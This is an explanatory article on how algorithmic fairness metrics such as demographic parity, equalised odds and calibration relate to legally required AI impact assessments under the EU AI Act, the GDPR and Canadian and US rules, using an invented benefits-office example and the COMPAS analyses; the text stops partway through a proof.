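# Using algorithmic fairness metrics in legally required AI impact assessments

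## What is a fairness metric, and what is an impact assessment?

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two or more groups of people. Such metrics come from statistics and computer science. An impact assessment is a document, written before an organisation uses a system, that forecasts how the system will affect people. It is a regulatory tool, and several laws now require organisations to write one for certain AI systems and to cover discrimination in it. Fairness metrics are relevant to an impact assessment when the assessor has to say whether, and by how much, a system will treat groups such as women and men differently.

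Suppose a benefits office receives more applications than its inspectors can check. It buys software that scores each application from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated chance that the claim is false. The office picks a threshold, say 70, sends every application above it to an inspector, and pays the rest without inspection. The threshold is the office's decision, and the office can change it without changing the software.

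Suppose the inspectors check all 2,000 applications from one month, including those the software let through. Real offices rarely do this, which causes problems later. Each application falls into one of four categories. A false claim that the software flagged is a true positive, and a false claim that it missed is a false negative. A correct claim that it flagged is a false positive, and a correct claim that it left alone is a true negative. Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix. A false negative costs the office money, while a false positive puts an honest applicant through an investigation.

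To look for discrimination, the office has to fill in the table separately for each protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, a guide to EU law for computer scientists, quotes the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Here are some invented figures for two groups of 1,000 applicants each:

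| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, flagged (true positive) | 140 | 60 |
| False claim, not flagged (false negative) | 60 | 40 |
| Correct claim, flagged (false positive) | 140 | 60 |
| Correct claim, not flagged (true negative) | 660 | 840 |

Four rates can be calculated from these counts. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here the share who made a false claim, which is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system flags, 28% in group A and 12% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of false claims that the system flags, 140 out of 200 in group A (70%) and 60 out of 100 in group B (60%). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags by mistake, 140 out of 800 in group A (17.5%) and 60 out of 900 in group B (6.7%). The false positive rate divides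 by everyone who made a correct claim, not by everyone flagged. Dividing group A's 140 by the 280 people flagged would instead give the share of flagged claims that were correct, which is 50%.

Each of these rates becomes a fairness metric when someone compares it across groups. For the same 2,000 applications, comparing selection rates shows that the office investigates group A more than twice as often as group B. Comparing false positive rates shows that an honest applicant in group A is about 2.6 times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. But the flagged applications show no difference between the groups, because exactly half of them are false claims in each. Formal criteria built on these comparisons include demographic parity and equalised odds, and no realistic system can meet all of these criteria at once when base rates differ.

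Something similar happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the American news organisation in 2016, used records from Broward County, Florida. The reporters counted any score above "low" as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, then filled in the four cells for 7,214 defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk. Northpointe, the developer, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates. The company instead compared how often flagged defendants in each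 group reoffended, and the rates were similar. By ProPublica's count, they were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward County data and showed that both sides' figures were correct. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with a gap that large, a score whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates.

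Chouldechova also points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that a score that meets a given criterion can still do unequal harm depending on how and where people use it. Her analysis covers cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty. But some US probation officers use a different score to decide who needs support and supervision, and there a high score may be closer to a benefit. At the benefits office, too, the same confusion matrix can go with very different harms. If a flag leads to a phone call offering help with the form, a false positive takes ten minutes of the applicant's time. If the flag stops payments for three months, the 140 honest people in group A may fall behind on their rent.

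### The assessment and its neighbours

An impact assessment is a documented forecast of what a flag will do to people. The organisation makes it before the system is in use. Guidance from the international standards body ISO (2025) covers how a system's foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups and society. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes impact assessments as a way to anticipate a system's wider effects on things like equality, human rights and data protection.

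The EU's AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain organisations will have to carry out from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Its aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, is to identify the specific risks to the rights of the people likely to be affected and the measures to take if those risks occur. The benefits office would have to describe who applies, what happens to a person between the flag and the inspector's decision, and how that person can complain. A fairness metric can supply part of the assessment, such as an estimate of how many honest applicants in each group will be investigated.

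Three other activities produce similar paperwork but are distinct. A bias audit, as the UK government describes it, examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. Filling in the table above and comparing its columns would be at least the core of a bias audit. The audit measures how the system behaves on existing data. The office can include the result in its impact assessment, but the audit doesn't cover anything that happens to an applicant after being flagged.

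A conformity assessment under the AI Act is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. It concerns the product, so the maker of the benefits software could complete it without knowing about this particular office. Monitoring comes afterwards. What the Act calls "post-market monitoring" is collecting and reviewing experience from a system's actual use to spot any need for correction. The office might predict in its impact assessment that 7% of honest applicants will face an investigation, then find through monitoring that the figure was 12%.

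Two different organisations carry out these activities. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. If the office had built the score itself and used it under its own name, it would be both.

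The split matters because neither organisation has all the relevant information. The provider knows how it built the model and what data it used to test it. The deployer knows who its applicants are and what its inspectors do with a flag, and in the example it also sets the threshold. Moving the threshold changes every cell of the matrix. When ProPublica repeated its analysis with the same COMPAS scores but counted only the top band as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, up from about twice as likely.

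In Broward County, a high COMPAS score also meant a noticeably lower risk for women than for men. Of the women with high scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men. According to ProPublica, Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county was not using it. An audit of everything Northpointe offered might well have found the problem solved, even though people in the county's jails were scored with the version the county had chosen.

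### What "operationalise" demands

Operationalising a value like fairness means turning it into something that a particular person can measure and act on. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. It named social benefits as one of the sensitive areas.

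The statement "the system must be fair" in a benefits office's assessment is too vague to act on. An instruction needs a defined quantity, data to calculate it, a tolerance, a person responsible, and a consequence when the result falls outside the tolerance.

A metric's name does not fully define the quantity to be measured. "Equal error rates" does not specify which error, at which threshold, between which groups, over what period, or what counts as the outcome. ProPublica, for example, had to define reoffending. It counted a new arrest within two years, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. A different definition would have changed which predictions counted as errors.

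Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that reporting every available metric does not avoid the choice, because somebody still has to decide whether the impacts are acceptable, and to do that they need to know which metric is most relevant to the application. Choosing after seeing the results seems even worse, because it allows the "fairness hacking" that Meding describes, where people pick whichever metric makes their system look fair. With the invented figures above, the office could do this by reporting only that half of its investigations in each group uncover a false claim.

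To calculate most of these rates, an assessor needs to know what the system predicted, what turned out to be true and which group each person belongs to. ProPublica got the scores through a public records request and took each defendant's race from the sheriff's classification. Its reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. This was a favourable case because the state had strong open-records laws and the two-year period for measuring reoffending had already passed. An office that has not yet switched on its system has no outcomes from it.

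A tolerance is the largest gap that the organisation is willing to accept. Two groups will almost never come out exactly equal, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that fairness criteria in practice hold only up to some tolerance. The UK government asks organisations what bias audit result is acceptable for safe deployment, and whether some bias is acceptable. The COMPAS figures show why organisations need to decide this in advance. Chouldechova treats the gap between 63% and 59% as parity, which is reasonable because, with 2,174 flagged Black defendants and 854 flagged white defendants, chance alone could just about account for it. Few people would treat 45% and 23% as parity. No statistical theorem determines where between 4 and 22 points a gap becomes unacceptable. Setting a tolerance is harder with smaller groups, because chance produces larger gaps and a strict tolerance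 will set off false alarms.

The person responsible must be able to change the system or how it is used, which is hard to arrange because the provider and deployer control different things. In most cases, only the provider can retrain the model. The deployer can raise the threshold, add a second check by a human or stop using the system. If the assessment names an analyst who can do none of these things, the analyst can report the gap but can't reduce it.

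This leaves the consequence. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research institute, warns that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them, and that regulators face the challenge of making organisations act on their findings. For the benefits office, a consequence could be a rule that if the false positive rates of any two groups differ by more than five percentage points for two months running, the head of the office suspends the score and the inspectors go back to checking applications at random. The numbers are debatable, but the office should agree on them before the first run, because by the time a gap appears it will have paid for the software and planned its inspectors' work around it.

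## What do the laws require an assessment to say about discrimination?

Whether the benefits office in the example must report any of the half a dozen possible numbers comparing groups A and B depends on the law it works under. EU law mostly doesn't require it to. The AI Act requires the office to describe the harm its software is likely to do to people, including discrimination, but the office can do this without numbers. The provider must test for bias, but it has to give the office only some of its findings.

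### Who has to assess, and from when

Article 27 concerns the uses of AI that the Act lists in Annex III and treats as high-risk, including hiring, education, policing, border control and access to public benefits. Only some organisations that use these systems have to write an assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an online copy of the article with the 2026 changes, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess any Annex III system they use, except those used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Anyone who uses AI to judge a person's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also write an assessment.

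Article 27 very likely covers the benefits office, because the office is a public body and Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. It doesn't cover a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with software, even though the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. The city council would have to write an assessment if it used the same software. Like the supermarket, most private employers and car insurers don't have to write one.

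It is less clear which private companies count as providing public services. Recital 96 connects the phrase to tasks in the public interest and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private landlord that houses some tenants for the council could argue that it is covered or that it is not. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to clarify who falls under the duty, particularly among these private companies. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, went further and criticised the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

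CECU expected the duty to begin in August 2026, the date then in the law, but legislators later postponed it. Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, that Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, so no deployer has yet had to complete one of these assessments.

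The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so a standard could in practice settle which fairness metric providers use, even though the Act doesn't name one. Until the standards exist, providers must choose a metric themselves.

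The delay may last longer for older software. Under the amended rules, later units of a system also get a grace period if the provider lawfully put one unit of the same type and model on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030. A benefits office that buys an established product in 2028 could therefore start using it without an assessment.

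### The six elements of Article 27

Article 27(1) lists six things the assessment must contain, none of which mentions discrimination by name. The assessment still covers discrimination because the deployer must assess the impact on fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to non-discrimination.

Element (a) is a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose. This description doesn't need to include metrics, but they all depend on it. The software only produces a score, so nobody can define a selection rate or a false positive until the office describes its threshold and what happens to the applications above it.

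The office must then state, under (b), how long and how often it intends to use the system, which is enough to convert a rate into a number of people. If the month in the example is typical, a year of monthly use would put 1,680 honest applicants in group A and 720 in group B under investigation.

Point (c) covers the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context. If the office calculates a fairness metric, it will compare these groups. But the article does not list which groups to cover. "Applicants for housing benefit" and "women over 60" are both categories of people, but an office that writes down only the first has no groups to compare.

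A fairness metric fits most naturally under element (d), the specific risks of harm to the people identified under (c). The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A group's false positive rate estimates the probability that an honest applicant in that group will face an investigation. Severity has to be assessed separately, for example from how long the office stops payments during an investigation. The deployer has to take into account what the provider has told it about the system, but (d) does not require it to run its own test. The deployer could write only that "the system may flag some groups more often than others". The authority might find that this lacks detail, but it would struggle to show that the article requires a number.

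On a stricter reading, an office that has results for each group must include them, because the article refers to *specific* risks and a warning that would fit any scoring system is hardly specific. That seems right where the results exist, but it's a weaker argument for making an office produce results it doesn't have. The 2026 amendments weaken it further, because the new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data to look for bias but adds that this "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

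Element (e) is a description of how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions. A comparison between groups would have to cover the inspectors' decisions here as well as the software's output. If inspectors cleared up doubtful flags with a phone call for applicants in group B but opened a full investigation for applicants in group A, equal false positive rates in the software would not reveal the unequal treatment. The office could record how often inspectors overrule the score for each group, though it only has to describe the oversight arrangements.

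Last, element (f) covers what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. A metric could trigger these measures, for example through a rule that the office suspends the score when the gap between groups grows too large. Without such a rule, the office would mostly depend on complaints to discover problems. Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of harm because an honest applicant knows that she was investigated but can't see how often the office investigates honest people in other groups.

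### Updating, notifying and the draft template

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one that the provider carried out. There is no fixed schedule for reviewing the assessment after that. The deployer has to update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date, so updates depend largely on whether the deployer notices. Including numbers, which the law doesn't require, makes this easier. If the office forecasts a false positive rate that turns out to be wrong, the assessment is plainly out of date, whereas almost any result would be consistent with "some risk of error".

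Once the assessment is complete, the deployer has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems on the market, and submit a filled-out template. Nothing in Article 27 requires the deployer to wait for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed a system into use before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The public will see less than the authority does, because public authorities only have to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, and banks and insurers do not have to enter one.

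The template is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 16 November 2026, with a draft explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission's AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. It is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use it once it is final. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems.

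The Commission's description of the draft doesn't mention metrics, test results or thresholds, and Article 27(1), which the questions follow, doesn't require them. Article 27(5) tasks the AI Office with helping deployers comply "in a simplified manner", which is a weak basis for adding a requirement that isn't in the article. Still, the final template could include a question such as "What error rates did the provider report for each group?" This would fit under element (d), because deployers already have to take the provider's information into account. It would probably do more to bring metrics into these assessments than general encouragement would, since every deployer would have to answer it.

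Deployers who want to start earlier can use academic work. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, analysed the legal obligations and set out key elements for a model template more than two years before the Commission's draft appeared. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded research projects on planning, risk identification and the role of participation. According to its legal notice, the document is not official EU guidance.

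### What the provider has to supply

Deployers rarely have the means to test a system before using it, so most of the evidence in their assessments will come from the provider. The AI Act places several duties on providers of high-risk systems.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. As part of this process, the provider must test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. This is the closest the main text of the Act comes to the defined quantity and tolerance that an assessor needs. But the article doesn't require any of the metrics to compare groups. Read alone, it would allow the provider of the benefits software to set and meet a target of 85% overall accuracy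 and do no further testing.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The duty to look for bias is clear, but it applies mainly to the data sets, and a model trained on data with the right share of each group can still make more mistakes about one of them.

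Annex IV, on technical documentation, partly closes this gap. It requires the provider to record the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". The provider therefore needs some metric for discrimination, but it can choose demographic parity, equalised odds or something else. The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the documentation in a simplified form.

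This documentation is written for authorities and the bodies that check conformity, and the benefits office has no general right to see it. The office does get the instructions for use under Article 13. These must include the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (which Article 15 also requires), any known circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used.

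Accuracy figures can leave out information the office needs. Suppose the provider's test data looked just like the office's 2,000 applications, and the software was right about 800 of the 1,000 people in group A and 900 of the 1,000 in group B. The provider could correctly state an accuracy of 85% in the instructions, or 80% and 90% if it decided that separate figures were appropriate. Neither version would show how much more often the software flags honest applicants in group A than in group B. The office needs the false positive rates to see that, measured at its own threshold, which may not be the one the provider tested.

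Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. The Commission was going to impose a single template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments removed that power and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. One drawback is that two providers may monitor different error rates, or not break them down by group, and their customers won't be able to compare the results.

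Neither Article 13 nor Article 27 guarantees that the office will get a false positive rate for each group. A deployer that wants these rates would be wise to require them in the purchase contract and to specify the threshold and the groups to compare.

### The data protection impact assessment

Many organisations already have to write another assessment for the same system. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required data protection impact assessments since 2018. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the personal data, must write one before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. That always includes systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

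Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't cover the supermarket that ranks job applicants, but the GDPR's requirement for a data protection impact assessment does. The supermarket will usually have to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out measures to address them. The GDPR's recitals list discrimination among those risks. One recital also says controllers should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling and prevent discriminatory effects. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the articles don't require a bias test or name a metric. The supermarket has to consider discrimination before it starts processing, but like the benefits office, it can do so in words, without calculating a metric.

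The GDPR is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. If a controller's assessment shows that a high risk would remain without further measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing the data. Article 27 of the AI Act only requires the deployer to submit its results.

The benefits office would have to do both assessments, and they overlap heavily. Under the original wording of Article 27(4), if the data protection assessment already met some of the obligations, the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" it. The 2026 wording lets the office cross-refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in, and the Commission's template has to allow for this. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows how a joint document might look. The organisation describes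 the project and the AI system once, then works out separately whether it needs each assessment.

Combining the assessments saves work but risks neglecting discrimination. A data protection assessment focuses on the processing of personal data, so it tends to cover subjects such as security, storage periods and access rights. An office could copy in detailed material on those subjects and still not say how many honest people it will investigate in each group. The amended article allows cross-references only where the earlier document already meets an obligation, so the office would still have to add that information.

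### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government has the longest-running scheme designed for automated decisions. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and most recently revised in June 2025, binds most federal departments. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before putting such a system into production, a department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The score from the questionnaire places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement.

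The directive also requires departments to test the data and the model for unintended biases before launch, and to monitor outcomes afterwards. This goes further than Article 27 because the organisation using the system must make sure the testing happens. The questionnaire is much weaker. A department must state whether it has a documented process for testing its data sets against biases, and a yes counts towards a lower risk score. The effect on the score is the same whether the test found a gap of two points or twenty. Neither the directive nor the questionnaire specifies which metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

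US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before deployment and complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. They had a year to meet these requirements.

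The memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that required agencies to check whether a system performed significantly differently across demographic groups, and to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. The earlier memorandum gave accuracy and precision as examples of what to compare, but it did not prescribe a fairness metric. The 2025 memorandum has no equivalent requirements. An agency might still compare groups in its testing or civil rights analysis, but it can instead test only overall performance and discuss civil rights in general terms.

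California's rules have almost the opposite scope to Article 27. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the state's consumer privacy law, and they apply to private businesses above certain size thresholds, not to public bodies. A business must carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including in lending, housing, education, healthcare and employment. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that was already under way. In each assessment, the business must identify the harms to consumers' privacy and weigh them against the benefits. The rules list unlawful discrimination as an example of a harm, and procedures to ensure that the technology doesn't discriminate as a possible safeguard, but they don't prescribe a test.

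Colorado came closest to requiring an assessment centred on discrimination. Its 2024 act would have required companies using high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. Companies would have had to analyse whether the system posed a foreseeable risk of "algorithmic discrimination", describe what they had done about it, and list the metrics they used to evaluate the system's performance. The act didn't specify which metrics to use. Legislators delayed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the requirement in May 2026, before any company had to complete an assessment.

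None of these laws names a fairness metric. New York City's rule on hiring tools does, but it requires a bias audit instead of an impact assessment.

| Law or policy | Who assesses | When | Is bias testing required? | Is a metric named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of credit scoring and of life and health insurance pricing | Before first use, from 2 December 2027; updated when an element changes | No | No |
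| EU AI Act, provider duties | Providers of high-risk systems | Before release and during use; from 2 December 2027 for the pre-release duties on Annex III systems | Yes | No, but the provider must record the one it used |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Controllers, including private employers | Before high-risk processing, since 2018 | No | No |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Before production, with later updates | Yes, of data and model | No |
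| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Before deploying high-impact AI | Testing is required, but not specifically for bias | No |
| California's privacy rules | Private businesses above size thresholds | Before the processing starts; by 31 December 2027 if it began before 2026 | No | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act (assessments repealed May 2026) | Companies using high-risk AI | Would have been yearly and after substantial changes | No, but an analysis of discrimination risk | No |

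## What do the three main criteria measure, and why can they not all hold?

Most of these laws leave the choice of metric to the provider or the deployer. The three main criteria are demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration. When two groups have different base rates, a system can't meet any two of them exactly unless its predictions are perfect or useless.

To use rounder figures for the benefits office, suppose it has 1,000 applicants in each group, and 40% of the claims in group A are false, compared with 20% in group B. The software finds 75% of the false claims in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct in each group. By these two measures, it treats the groups identically.

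In group A, the software flags 300 of the 400 false claims. If those 300 make up 60% of its flags in that group, it must flag 500 applications in total, including 200 correct claims. In group B, it flags 150 of the 200 false claims, so the same 60% share means 250 flags in total, including 100 correct claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, flagged | 300 | 150 |
| False claims, not flagged | 100 | 50 |
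| Correct claims, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Correct claims, not flagged | 400 | 700 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 12.5% |

An honest applicant in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

### What each criterion compares

In the formulas for the criteria, G is a person's group, S is their score, and F = 1 means that they are flagged. Y = 1 means that their claim is actually false, and Y = 0 means that it is correct. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability that someone in group A is flagged.

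Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

Independence, the version of demographic parity for scores, requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, which amounts to demographic parity at every possible threshold. Demographic parity addresses the complaint "the office investigates people in my group more often than other people". The complaint is justified in the example, where the office investigates 50% of one group and 25% of the other. But demographic parity takes no account of whether claims are false, so an office that chose whom to investigate at random would satisfy it. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

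Equalised odds compares people whose claims turned out the same way. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Separation is the version of equalised odds for scores, and it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates at every threshold. An honest applicant who objects to being more likely to face an investigation than an honest person in the other group is complaining about unequal false positive rates. The software in the example fails equalised odds because its false positive rates are unequal, although its true positive rates are equal.

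When a flag brings help, true positive rates matter more to the people affected. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, describe a school that predicts which students will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. A student who needed tutoring and didn't get it could complain that the school was more likely to overlook students from her group.

Calibration concerns what a score means. With scores written as proportions, so that 70 becomes 0.7, it requires for every score s and in both groups:

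P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

The matching complaint is "my score exaggerates the risk for people in my group". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan add in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that if the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups, the person reading it has a reason to treat the groups differently.

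The software in the example isn't calibrated. The office flags claims that score above 70, so if each score matched the percentage chance that the claim was false, more than 70% of the flagged claims would be false, but only 60% are.

A calibrated score can still be very poor. Software that gave everyone in group A a score of 40 and everyone in group B a score of 20 would be perfectly calibrated, because those are the groups' base rates. With a threshold of 30, the office would investigate everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

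### Calibration, sufficiency and predictive parity

Researchers use the word "calibration" for more than one condition. Chouldechova's definition only requires a score to carry the same risk in both groups, whatever that risk is. This weaker condition is sufficiency:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Suppose that in both group A and group B, half of the applicants who score 80 have made false claims. The score is higher than the actual risk, so it isn't calibrated, but the error is the same for both groups, so the score can still satisfy sufficiency. The provider could fix the calibration by relabelling 80 as 50.

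Predictive parity, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, is about flags. It requires the same share of flags to be correct in each group:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

Even a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, because predictive parity groups together everyone above the threshold. Suppose a product gives every flagged applicant a score of 75 or 90, and flags at those scores are correct 75% and 90% of the time in both groups. In group A, 200 people score 75 and 100 score 90, so 240 of the 300 flags are correct, or 80%. In group B, 100 people score 75 and 200 score 90, so 255 of the 300 flags are correct, or 85%.

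Predictive parity also covers only flagged applications. In the main example, 60% of flags are correct in both groups, but among unflagged applications, 20% of the claims in group A are false (100 out of 500), compared with 6.7% in group B (50 out of 750). For a yes-or-no output, sufficiency would require both rates to be equal across the groups. If a provider describes a product as "calibrated across groups", the deployer should therefore ask which of these conditions the provider tested.

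### Where the gap in false positive rates comes from

Chouldechova derived a formula that links the false positive rate to the other quantities in the example. Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate, and PPV the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. A group of N people includes N × p false claims, and the software flags N × p × TPR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of correct claims, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

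FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33.3%. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 12.5%.

Only the first factor, the odds that a claim is false, differs between the groups. These odds are 2.67 times as high in group A, so its false positive rate is also 2.67 times as high. The provider cannot change that ratio by modifying the software as long as PPV and TPR stay equal across the groups.

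The same formula shows that the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap ProPublica found in COMPAS false positive rates. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If TPR and PPV had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would also have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. It was nearly twice as high, mainly because the score also flagged a much larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants (72%) than among white defendants (52%).

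The base rates in the formula also count only recorded reoffending. Chouldechova points out that the Broward County data show who was caught reoffending, and that police may catch reoffenders from one group more often than those from another. If they do, part of the gap that the formula forces comes from how reoffending was recorded.

An office that wants to change the outcome has to give up one of the equalities it started with. The table shows three ways to do this using only a lottery.

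| What the office does | Selection rate, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Flags that are correct, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software | 50% / 25% | 75% / 75% | 33.3% / 12.5% | 60% / 60% |
| Drops half of group A's flags at random | 25% / 25% | 37.5% / 75% | 16.7% / 12.5% | 60% / 60% |
| Drops five in eight of group A's flags at random | 18.8% / 25% | 28.1% / 75% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 60% / 60% |
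| Ignores the software for a random third of group B and flags three-quarters of them | 50% / 41.7% | 75% / 75% | 33.3% / 33.3% | 60% / 36% |

Dropping half of group A's flags achieves demographic parity. Dropping five in eight of them equalises the false positive rates, but the office then finds only 28% of the false claims in group A. The last option achieves equalised odds by investigating 167 more honest people in group B, without helping anyone in group A.

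In a similar calculation for COMPAS, Chouldechova found that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to white defendants' level, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let PPV differ between groups, for example by setting a different threshold for each. Even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

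### Why each pair of criteria conflicts

Chouldechova's formula applies to flags at a single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for scores. Under that theorem, scores that are calibrated in each group cannot also have equal averages across groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it. Separation requires the whole distributions of those scores to match, not just their averages, so it is also incompatible with calibration.

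According to the theorem, a score can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. With perfect prediction, every false claim scores 100 and every correct claim scores 0. With equal base rates, the office could give everyone the same score, which would satisfy the conditions but would not help the inspectors. More informative scores may also satisfy them.

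The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of correct claims and y the average score of false claims, both written as proportions. If the score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

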